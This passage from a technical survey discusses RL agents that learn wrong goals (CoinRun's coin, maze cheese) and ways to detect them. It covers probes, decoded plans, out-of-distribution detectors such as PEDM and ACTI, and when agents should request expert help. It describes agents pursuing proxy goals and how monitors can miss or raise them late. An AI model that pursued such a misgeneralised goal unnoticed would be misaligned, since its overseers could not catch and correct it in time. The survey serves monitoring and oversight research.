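The comparison has also drawn a published objection. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with displaced coins came from Procgen's slightly different version, so the change in attribution may partly reflect the change of version. The team also used the displaced-coin levels both to select the features and to measure their influence, so a coin feature with a weaker influence than before might have dropped out of the selection.

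Even without these problems, the coin's attribution could fall for two reasons. The feature might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or it might respond as before but have less effect on the forecast. In the second case, information about the coin would still be in the activations, where a detector could in principle find it. The analysis does not distinguish between the two, so it neither confirms nor refutes Trinh and colleagues' inference that the latent representation omits the coin.

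### Probing for cheese

Experiments with mazes have given clearer results. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) used PPO to train a maze agent whose network has modified layers that are easier to analyse. They then trained linear probes on 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square and 2,000 with no cheese.

They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the probe's "cheese" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of mazes with cheese that the probe finds):

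F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect probe scores 100%. Since half of these mazes contain cheese, a probe that always answers "cheese" scores 67%, and one that never does scores 0%.

| Part of the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 99.9% |
| Outputs of the six residual blocks | 99.9% to 100% |
| Gated convolutions inside those blocks | 0% to 69% |
| Fully connected layer before the outputs | 68% |
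| Action logits | 81% |
| Value output | 3% |

A residual block adds the result of its inner convolution to an unchanged copy of its input. Information about the cheese therefore remains in the block's output even where a probe can hardly find it in the inner convolution.

A low score near the end of the network means that a particular probe failed to find the cheese, but some of the information may still be there. The probe did better on the logits than on the fully connected layer, even though the network calculates the logits from that layer and the logits therefore cannot contain more information about the cheese.

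If other agents are similar, the coin may be easier to find in earlier layers of the CoinRun novice than in the layer Trinh and colleagues used, though those earlier layers would also contain more information about the scenery.

But this agent is not known to have misgeneralised. Oozeer and colleagues trained it on the ordinary version of the game, in which the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, and they mention no restriction on its position. The agent had to locate the cheese to earn its reward, so it would be surprising if the network did not encode the cheese's position. The probes also had an easier task than a detector of displaced cheese would, because they only had to distinguish cheese on one square from no cheese at all, rather than one position from another.

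### A misgeneralising agent that still tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that does misgeneralise. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always somewhere in a 5-by-5 block in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

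Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to reach it, so the agent seems to respond to how close the cheese looks.

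They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high activations were where the cheese was.

To check whether the policy uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels carry mainly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

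Setting one activation out of 32,768, a single point in one channel, to a high value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

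The first two claims hold for this agent even though it pursues the wrong goal in many mazes. This differs from what Trinh and colleagues inferred about CoinRun, plausibly because of the training levels. Running right was enough in CoinRun, but this agent had to find the cheese for the last few steps because it could be on various squares within its block.

Mini and colleagues did not test whether a detector would flag the displaced cheese, but there is some reason to think it would. On training mazes, the 11 channels should peak only near the top right, so a peak elsewhere would be unusual. Since the image shows the whole maze, the detector could raise an alarm before the agent's first move.

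However, the researchers selected those channels because they already knew that the cheese mattered. A detector that reads the whole layer gets only 9% of its input from them, and the other channels vary with the layout of the maze. The detector would also trigger many unnecessary requests for help, because the agent reached the cheese on its own in most of the mazes studied. The three distances could help predict when the agent won't reach it, but Mini and colleagues fitted that prediction to records of what the agent did after the cheese had moved, which designers don't have before deployment.

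*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) seems to contradict these findings. Trim and Grayston inspected a maze network from Langosco and colleagues and saw no channel focused on the cheese in the layers they examined. But they judged the channels by eye, using few mazes, and they suggest that deeper layers may be needed to identify the cheese. The replacement experiments by Mini and colleagues are stronger evidence.

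Trim and Grayston also recorded how confident the agent was. In a maze with no cheese, it moved up with a probability above 80%. With the cheese in the bottom left, its preferred move had a probability of 69%. When they placed the agent in the top right corner and the cheese in the bottom left, its preferred move had a probability of only about 51%. These are single mazes, but they resemble the CoinRun result, with the agent least confident once it is in the wrong place.

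The network has 15 outputs, although the maze allows only five different actions. Seven of the outputs do nothing. This is another problem with using entropy as a help signal, because entropy rises when the network splits probability between outputs with the same effect, even though there is no doubt about what the agent will do.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

A network might also encode where the agent is going. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make the level unsolvable. Unlike the CoinRun agents, this agent has a memory, and its network performs three rounds of computation before each action.

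The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the level, and if so from which direction. They trained others to predict whether the agent will push a box off that square, and if so in which direction. Each probe outputs one of the four directions or "never", and its only input is one layer's 32 activations for that square.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than ones that read the same squares from the raw observation, so most of the computation needed to predict the agent's moves must have happened in the network itself. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

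They also changed the plans. A probe has a list of weights w for each answer, and adding those weights to the activations g for a square pushes the network towards encoding that answer:

g′ = g + w

Each test level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. The researchers edited the activations to encode "never" along the short route and a first step along the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

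| Edit to the network's third layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan therefore exists before the agent acts and affects what the agent does. This agent was trained to solve Sokoban levels and pursued that goal, so the experiment does not involve a misgeneralised goal.

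### Could a decoded plan give an early alarm?

In CoinRun, such an alarm might use a probe to predict which squares the character will pass through. A separate program would find the coin in the image and check whether the route touches it. If the route misses the coin, the system would ask for help before the character jumps.

The network would not have to encode the coin. Two ledges with the same latent representation would produce the same decoded route, but the program would detect a coin on only one of them.

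However, someone has to tell the program that the coin is what matters. A designer who can do that could use a simpler rule to request help whenever the coin is not at the end of the level. Unlike that rule, decoding the plan avoids unnecessary requests when the agent is going to run into the coin anyway, as CoinRun novices often do.

A CoinRun agent may also have no plan to decode, since running right and reacting to obstacles may not require one. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network and in an agent for a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents plan in general.

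An alarm could also come too early. The Sokoban agent sometimes formed an unworkable plan and then corrected it, so a system that reacted to the first plan would have asked for help needlessly. Waiting a few steps would help in a game where standing still is safe. The probes would also have to stay accurate in unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues give examples of sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, but these examples are not enough to establish an error rate.

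Bush and colleagues did not use the plans to trigger requests for help. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a decoded plan can be used to detect a misgeneralised goal.

### More varied training levels

Changes to training could correct the agent's goal, so that it needs less help, or make the network respond more clearly to unfamiliar situations, so that the agent asks for help at better times. The published experiments mainly measure whether the goal improves.

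Moving the coin in a few training levels did a lot to correct the CoinRun agents, but the maze agents were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained them with the cheese placed at random in a region at the upper right of the maze, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using its usual location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that enlarging the region still leaves the cheese roughly where the proxy predicts, whereas a coin halfway along a level directly contradicts "move right".

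Shah and colleagues found that longer training runs can add the missing variety. In their gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy one monster each. An agent trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. When run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps also had training time after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

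These changes to training remove some of the need for help. Their effect on help signals is less clear, because neither team measured one. An agent that has to find the coin must encode it, which should make more information available to a help signal. But coins in the middle of a level also become familiar, so a detector fitted to the new training levels is unlikely to flag them. Any improvement in the signal would have to be on variations still missing from training, such as a coin of a different colour.

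An agent may also fail even if it encodes the right objects. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. The test changed only this ratio, with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

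### Training on the worst levels

Minimax regret, the method proposed by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, tries to find the missing variety automatically. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best possible return V on that level and the return the policy earns:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

Ordinary training keeps the average regret low, whereas minimax regret looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the levels.

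Suppose one training maze in 1,000 has cheese away from the corner, and an agent that always goes to the corner earns 0 in that maze instead of 1. The agent's average regret is 0.001, but an adversary would present only such mazes and raise the regret to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret also earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same set. This holds when the agent can observe everything about the level it is in, and the guarantee is weaker when the agent has only partial information.

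Real training methods only approximate this. In small maze worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned misgeneralised goals. Regret-based methods, especially the more advanced ones, made this less common but did not eliminate it. They also need a correct reward on the unusual levels, where designers may never have considered what the reward should be.

Training for minimax regret removes some of the need for help, but it doesn't give the agent a help signal, because calculating regret requires the true reward, which the deployed agent does not have. Designers could also keep some of the adversary's levels out of training and test help signals on them. This would provide the failures caused by a wrong goal that were missing from the rehearsal used by Danesh and colleagues.

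### Asking which goal is right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *CoinRun*, using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, where it received no reward. It moved mainly to the right and stored images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about what earns reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

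The researchers then built two agents. The first, a "prudent" agent, pursued the average of the two hypothetical rewards. For the second, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with displaced coins, using that hypothesis as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
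| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person has chosen | 71.70% |

Each agent was tested on 50,000 levels, so chance cannot explain these differences. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the standard agent's 3.63-point lead over the baseline to its skill at avoiding obstacles, so the lead does not show that it was looking for coins. They saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation.

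These percentages are hard to compare with the scores from Plaut's experiment, in which the unaided novice seems to have reached the coin in about four out of five levels. The two studies may have placed the coins differently. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

ACE removes some of the need for help by correcting the agent's goal, and it also changes what the agent asks for. A person answered one question about the goal, and that answer served for all 50,000 test levels, so the person didn't have to supply one action at a time. However, the agent first had to spend time in the new environment without knowing the right goal. This was harmless in CoinRun, but it would be unsafe in an environment where the first mistake could cause damage.

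The two hypotheses might also provide a new help signal. An ordinary ensemble fails in CoinRun if all its members have learned to run right. ACE uses unlabelled images from the new levels to find hypotheses that differ, so a system could ask for help when they disagree. But a reward hypothesis scores only the present situation, so the two would disagree at the coin or at the wall, when it may already be too late. To get an earlier warning, designers would have to train a policy for each hypothesis and compare the policies' actions as the coin comes into view, which Armstrong and colleagues did not test.

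### Predicting a goal from the training history

If designers could predict which wrong goal an agent is likely to learn, they would know where to supervise it. Brown and Young's maze agents chose consistently between unfamiliar pairs of objects, and the researchers also tried to predict those choices from the agents' training. They trained some agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others to reach two objects in order.

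Agents often kept goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two objects had a colour or shape in common, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. Overall, shape had more influence than colour, unlike in the maze, where most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

Brown and Young's model gives each object a value based on its similarity to the objects that earned reward. Suppose shape counts four times as much as colour, and training has given the red cross a value of 5. A blue cross then has a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1. The model converts the difference of 3 into odds, so the agent should prefer the blue cross to the red ring by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1.

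The real model uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents in the full study. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects earned reward. The researchers trained only one agent for each training history, which is a reason for caution because agents trained alike varied in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. They also used only one type of network.

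The model's "latent variables" summarise an agent's preferences and are not activations that a detector could read, so this study does not improve the help signal. The model also does not remove any need for help by itself, but designers could use it to decide which pairs of objects to include in training or which situations to give to an expert from the start.

The persistence of early goals also matters when correcting an agent after its initial training. If CoinRun agents behaved like these maze agents, a second stage of training with displaced coins might not fully remove their habit of running to the right. Langosco and colleagues instead mixed displaced coins into the training levels, so their result does not show how well a later correction would work.

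## Early alarms, late alarms and the cost of waiting

If nothing in an agent's network reveals a coming mistake, a system can still look for evidence in what happens afterwards. That evidence may be clearer, but the alarm may then come too late for an expert to undo the damage. The main experiments on such alarms use faulty sensors, sticking controls and altered physics, which are closer to capability failure than to goal misgeneralisation.

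### Signals that depend on the outcome of an action

One approach is to check whether the environment still responds to actions as it used to. Designers train a *dynamics model* on ordinary runs to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use its prediction error as the help signal. A common baseline, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), trains several networks, draws several predictions ŝ from each and keeps the smallest error:

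zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖²

Keeping only the smallest prediction error avoids some false alarms when outcomes are partly random. If an obstacle may move left or right, the score stays low as long as one prediction is right.

The formula includes sₜ₊₁, the state that follows the action, so the system cannot calculate the score until the agent has acted.

A system can avoid this delay by measuring how much several dynamics models disagree, since their predictions depend only on the current state and the proposed action. But if a wind starts to push a drone sideways, the models may keep making similar predictions that are all wrong. Their disagreement would rise only once the wind had carried the drone somewhere unfamiliar.

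Missing reward can be an even slower signal. Suppose the critic in CoinRun forecasts 9.9 when the character reaches the right-hand wall, which corresponds to a reward of 10 about ten steps later. If the character stays there and the forecast doesn't change, each step falls short of the forecast by only 9.9 − 0.999 × 9.9, or about 0.01. The *cumulative sum* method (CUSUM) adds up small deviations like this:

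gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the deviation at step t and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. With k = 0.005 and a threshold of 0.25, the alarm goes off after about 50 steps at the wall. The system also has to observe rewards after deployment, which may not be possible.

A check for stalled progress needs neither a model nor a reward. For example, it could request help when the character's position has not changed for 50 steps. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier algorithm of this kind, Leave No Trace, which requests human help if a robot in training fails to return to its starting conditions.

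### A benchmark with nine kinds of fault

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The agent had mastered the task. Each observation consists of eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and tilt.

The researchers fitted every detector to 30 ordinary runs of up to 500 steps and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults, which always began at step 166. Five of the faults affected sensor readings: added noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and readings that arrive late. The researchers edited these into recordings of ordinary runs, so the agent never responded to them. The other four faults affected the lander while the agent was flying it. In one, the engine control stuck. In the other three, the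 lander's movements became larger than normal, either at once, gradually over 200 steps, or only when the main engine fired.

The researchers report three main measures. AUROC is the chance that a score from a faulty run is higher than one from an ordinary run, and guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. A useless detector has a rate of about 95%. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. When there was no alarm, they recorded a delay of 334 steps, the length of the rest of the run.

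### Separating a fault from the passage of time

These measures can be misleading if a detector's score rises during ordinary runs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) explain in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a dynamics model's errors often grow towards the end of a run or when the agent makes contact with something.

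Suppose a detector's score rises from 1 at step 100 to 2 at step 300 in every ordinary run, and a fault at step 166 has no effect on it. Comparing steps 100 and 300 of the faulty run would wrongly suggest that the detector had found the fault. Comparing step 300 of the faulty run with the same step of an ordinary run from the same starting conditions shows no reaction, because both scores are 2. The researchers call the ordinary scores used in this comparison *matched-time negatives*.

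The effect was large in LunarLander. One detector estimates how quickly similar trajectories drift apart (Lyapunov divergence). Its AUROC was 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps within a run, but 0.54 when they compared steps at matched times. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87. When the researchers labelled the last two-thirds of ordinary runs as faulty, the Lyapunov detector scored 0.81 although there was no fault to detect.

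In the later paper, Mittag and colleagues repeated the check on ordinary runs with fifteen detectors in six environments, and eight appeared to detect the non-existent faults. In an early trial with a single policy, adding the agent's action to a detector's input also appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in comparisons within runs. The gain was 0.01 with matched times and ten policies per environment.

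The same problem could affect studies of help requests. A signal that only rises with time triggers most of its requests late in the level, which could look like a reaction to the right-hand wall. Researchers could test for this in CoinRun by running each level twice, once with the coin in its usual place and once with it moved. They could compare scores only until the ordinary run ended at the coin, so they would have no matched scores for a long wait at the wall. But the comparison would cover the approach to the moved coin, where an early alarm would have to occur.

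### Accurate detectors can raise late alarms

The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults, using matched times for the AUROC and the false-positive rate.

| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Wrong predictions of the next state | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, slopes or variation in recent readings | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
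| Kernel density | States that were rare in ordinary runs | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several models' predictions | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Readings that a compression network reconstructs badly | 0.71 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state, adjusted for normal variation | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Trajectories that separate unusually fast | 0.54 | 74% | 262 |
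| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations from normal | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM distinguished faulty steps from ordinary ones best, but it had the longest average delay because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of ordinary data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile instead. Many scores from faulty runs therefore stayed below PEDM's threshold even though they were higher than the matched ordinary scores.

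The trade-off between accuracy and delay was clearest when the lander's movements suddenly became larger. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and an average delay of 297 steps. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.90, but its delay was only 27 steps.

A short delay alone is not good evidence that a detector works. A detector that raises false alarms on 5% of steps, independently of one another, will on average raise one within about 20 steps of any fault by chance. When the movements were larger only while the main engine fired, PEDM never raised an alarm. CUSUM was the fastest detector, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

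Small faults were also much harder to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.61 when they were 1.15 times.

When the engine control stuck, the kernel-density detector did best, with an AUROC of 0.92. Mittag and colleagues caution that it responded to states that were rare in ordinary runs, which the lander reached by repeating the wrong engine command, and did not identify the fault itself. The alarm depended on the fault's consequences and came after 45 steps on average, much as the help requests in CoinRun came mostly at the wall.

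All these figures come from one simulated environment and one trained policy, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the benchmark. They are better evidence that accuracy and speed don't always go together than that any particular detector is best.

### A detector with two features

Detectors can be much simpler than PEDM. DEEDEE, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DEEDEE*, looks at the last ten readings from each sensor and calculates two numbers. One is their mean. The other measures how similar the latest reading x₁₀ is to the nine before it:

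k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

The researchers set s to 1.5 and tune σ. If all ten readings are equal, k is 1.5. If σ is 1 and the latest reading is 0.5 higher than the other nine, d is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and k falls to 0.16, while the mean rises by only 0.05. The similarity k therefore responds strongly to sudden changes, and the mean responds to lasting ones. For each sensor, an isolation forest (a set of random decision trees) scores how unusual k and the mean are, and the detector averages the scores across sensors.

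Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on a cart that balances a pole and on two simulated robot arms. In 24 tests, they added noise that carried over from one step to the next, either to the agent's observations or to the state and action before each transition. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of them. (They report that it did in all 24, but in their results for strong observation noise on one of the arms, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82.) PEDM likely did worse because it checks one transition at a time, and noise that changes smoothly can leave each transition looking plausible.

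PEDM did far better than DEEDEE on most of the severe changes to the same arm's control or physics. In four of the five tests, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. DEEDEE's main advantage is faster training, which took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM.

The study does not report detection delays, so its results don't show which detector would lead to earlier requests for help. It also compares steps within the same run, before and after a fault starts, so some of the apparent success could come from scores that rise over time even without a fault.

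### Running transitions backwards

The later paper by Mittag and colleagues tests a detector called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). It uses two models, one that predicts the next state from the current one and one that works backwards from the next state to the current one. Each model gives a probability density q for the transition that took place, and the detector takes the difference between their logarithms:

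iₜ = ln q_forward(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − ln q_backward(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The idea was that some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and subtracting one value from the other would cancel out this shared difficulty. The detector then compares iₜ with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of ordinary runs:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

For example, if iₜ is 2 and ordinary runs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 at that step, zₜ is 2. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

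The researchers trained ten policies in each of six environments, including LunarLander, three simulated walking robots and a small version of the game Breakout. Their main comparison uses the four faults whose strength they could control in every environment: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck control. They chose the strengths before running any detector, so they could not pick ones that favoured a particular detector.

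| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single-prediction dynamics model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |

ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen detectors. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.92 and PEDM scored 0.83. Removing the backward model did not significantly change the AUROC and led to alarms about 2 steps earlier, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the version with only the forward model. The gains came mainly from averaging over recent steps. Including the action and comparing each score with the usual value at the same step contributed less.

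For medium-strength faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Four extra steps hardly matter in a CoinRun episode with 800 steps left, but they could matter a great deal when a robot arm is about to knock something over.

PEDM's average delay was 272 steps in the first benchmark and only 12.5 here. The environments and faults differed, but so did the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues now set at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores for nearly every detector, including PEDM. With this threshold, alarms come earlier, but each detector also flags about 5% of ordinary steps.

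Comparing each score with ordinary scores from the same step would also be harder in CoinRun. Every level has a different layout, so the character might be on flat ground at step 100 in one level and in mid-air in another. Once the character had been at the wall for longer than any ordinary run lasted, there would be no ordinary scores to compare with.

### What moving a coin leaves unchanged

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide the interaction between an agent and its environment into five parts that can change. They count a layout fixed at the start of a run as part of the starting state, so a displaced coin would be a change in the starting state.

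| Part of the interaction | Changed in the main fault tests | Changed by moving the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, including the layout | No | Yes |
| How sensors turn the state into observations | Yes | No |
| How the computer carries out the policy | No | No |
| How the state responds to an action | Yes | No |
| How the environment calculates reward | No | No |

The fault tests and the CoinRun test therefore have nothing in common in this table. When the coin moves, the camera works normally, the character jumps as far as before and touching the coin still earns 10 points. A dynamics model that predicts the character's movements should still be accurate when the character jumps over the coin.

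A model that predicts whole images might react slightly earlier, when the coin scrolls into view where ordinary levels have only scenery. But the coin is small, and the model can't predict what scenery will appear at the edge of the screen in a randomly generated level, so its usual errors there could mask the error caused by the coin. The only image-based environment in the ACTI tests was the small version of Breakout. ACTI's AUROC there was 0.91, its lowest across the six environments, and the faults did not involve a displaced object.

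A detector that uses rewards can catch changes that other detectors miss, but it can be slower to raise an alarm. As a check, Mittag and colleagues altered only the rewards in some recordings. None of the fifteen detectors' scores changed, because none of them used rewards, while a CUSUM detector that did use them reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the largest alterations. In CoinRun, however, the first sign of a missing reward comes when the level fails to end at the wall.

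Some changes are impossible to detect before the agent acts. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with a probability of 0.7 and has a working camera. After the change, it starts on the left with a probability of 0.3, but the camera mirrors the view. The agent still appears to start on the left 70% of the time, so only its movements can reveal the mirroring. A displaced coin, by contrast, is visible in the image before the character makes a mistake, so an early alarm is possible in principle.

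The fault tests also measure delay from the start of the fault, not from the agent's first serious mistake. An alarm 11 steps after a sensor fails could still be early if the lander would not crash for another 100 steps. To tell whether an alarm came early enough, researchers would have to record when an expert could no longer prevent the crash.

### When an early alarm is worth more than a late one

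An unreliable early alarm can be more useful than a reliable late one. Suppose that requests cost the same under either method, and that an expert who arrives early prevents the whole loss. The early alarm catches a share *e* of failures. The late alarm catches a share *l*, but by then the expert can recover only a share *r* of the loss. If each failure costs L, the early alarm saves e × L on average and the late one saves r × l × L. The early alarm is better when:

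e > r × l

The table applies this rule to an early alarm that catches 30% of failures and a late alarm that catches 95%.

| Recoverable share r | Loss avoided by the early alarm | Loss avoided by the late alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 85.5% | Late |
| 0.5 | 30% | 47.5% | Late |
| 0.32 | 30% | 30% | About equal |
| 0.1 | 30% | 9.5% | Early |

The rule fits the two CoinRun experiments on help requests, where *r* at the wall was close to zero with one-step help and much higher when the expert kept control. If an expert collects the coin 200 steps later than an early alarm would have allowed, the discounted reward falls to 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, of its value with the early alarm. In Plaut's proposed version of the game, where achieving the wrong goal kills the character, *r* would be zero at the wall, and any early alarm that caught some failures would be better than a late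 one.

The penalties are rarely equal in practice. Suppose one level in five would end in failure, a failure loses 10 points and *r* is 0.1. The early alarm then saves 0.6 points per level and the late one 0.19. If each request loses 0.05 points, the early alarm is still the better choice unless it causes more than about eight extra requests per level. An early alarm that flags 5% of steps would make ten requests in a 200-step level, which is too many if the late alarm makes hardly any.

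Designers can also use both alarms. If the late alarm catches the same share of the failures the early one misses as it does of failures overall, the two together avoid e + (1 − e) × r × l of the loss. With *r* at 0.5, this is 63%, compared with 47.5% for the late alarm alone. The combination is worthwhile if the additional loss avoided outweighs the burden of the extra requests.

### Predicting when a mistake becomes permanent

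To use this rule, designers need to know how much of a loss an expert could recover, and that amount may change suddenly. A robot arm can pull an object back from the edge of a table but can't retrieve it once it has fallen. Xie and colleagues call a state *irreversible* if the agent cannot get from it back to its usual starting states, and they train a classifier to recognise such states. In Plaut and colleagues' theorems on irreversible environments, the agent instead handles them by learning from an expert's actions.

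The classifier needs labeled examples, but having a person label every state would take a lot of work. Within a run, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the algorithm can use binary search to find where the run becomes irreversible. A person labels the middle state, which determines the labels for one half of the run, and the process repeats on the other half. A run of 10,000 steps then needs about 14 labels instead of 10,000.

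The agent uses the classifier to learn which actions to avoid. Once it enters an irreversible state, the algorithm assigns it a constant reward slightly below the lowest ordinary one, R_min − ε, at every later step. The value of entering such a state is therefore:

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

If ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, this comes to −10. No ordinary run can be worth less than 0, so the agent learns to prefer actions it can undo.

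Xie and colleagues also prove that if the classifier's estimate is within δ of the truth in every state, the learned policy loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)² compared with the best one. With the same numbers and a δ of 0.01, this allows a loss of 220, although the best possible return is 100. The error would have to be below about 0.0005 to guarantee a loss of less than 10, so the theorem gives little assurance for a realistic classifier.

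In simulated object-manipulation tests with robots, the algorithm needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. These were late alarms, since the agent asked a person to reset the environment only when the classifier indicated that it was already stuck. Before that point, the method relied on the agent having learned to avoid getting stuck. The tests took place during training, when the agent received reward and a person could correct the labels at each intervention.

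The same classifier could trigger earlier requests if a dynamics model predicted the next state and the agent asked for help before entering an irreversible one. This could be useful when the agent has the wrong goal, because whether it can get back does not depend on its goal. If a CoinRun character cannot climb back onto a ledge, dropping from it is irreversible whether or not the ledge has a coin, so the agent could ask for help before dropping without recognising the coin. The oracle policy limited to the novice's latent representation similarly tended to ask near ledges.

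Such a rule would also trigger requests at every drop that the character cannot climb back up, even where there is no coin. It would miss coins that the character passed on flat ground, though an expert could still go back for those. Xie and colleagues did not study misgeneralised goals, so it is unknown whether a classifier trained on ordinary levels would detect enough of the places where a mistake becomes irreversible.

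## Robots and language-model agents that request help

Most of the help signals described so far need only ordinary runs, which designers use to learn what is familiar and set a threshold. For newer robots and language-model agents, researchers often train detectors on recorded failures as well. This can make a detector much better at recognising those kinds of failure, but the recordings will not include a wrong goal that nobody has foreseen.

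### Help triggers from a robot's action tokens

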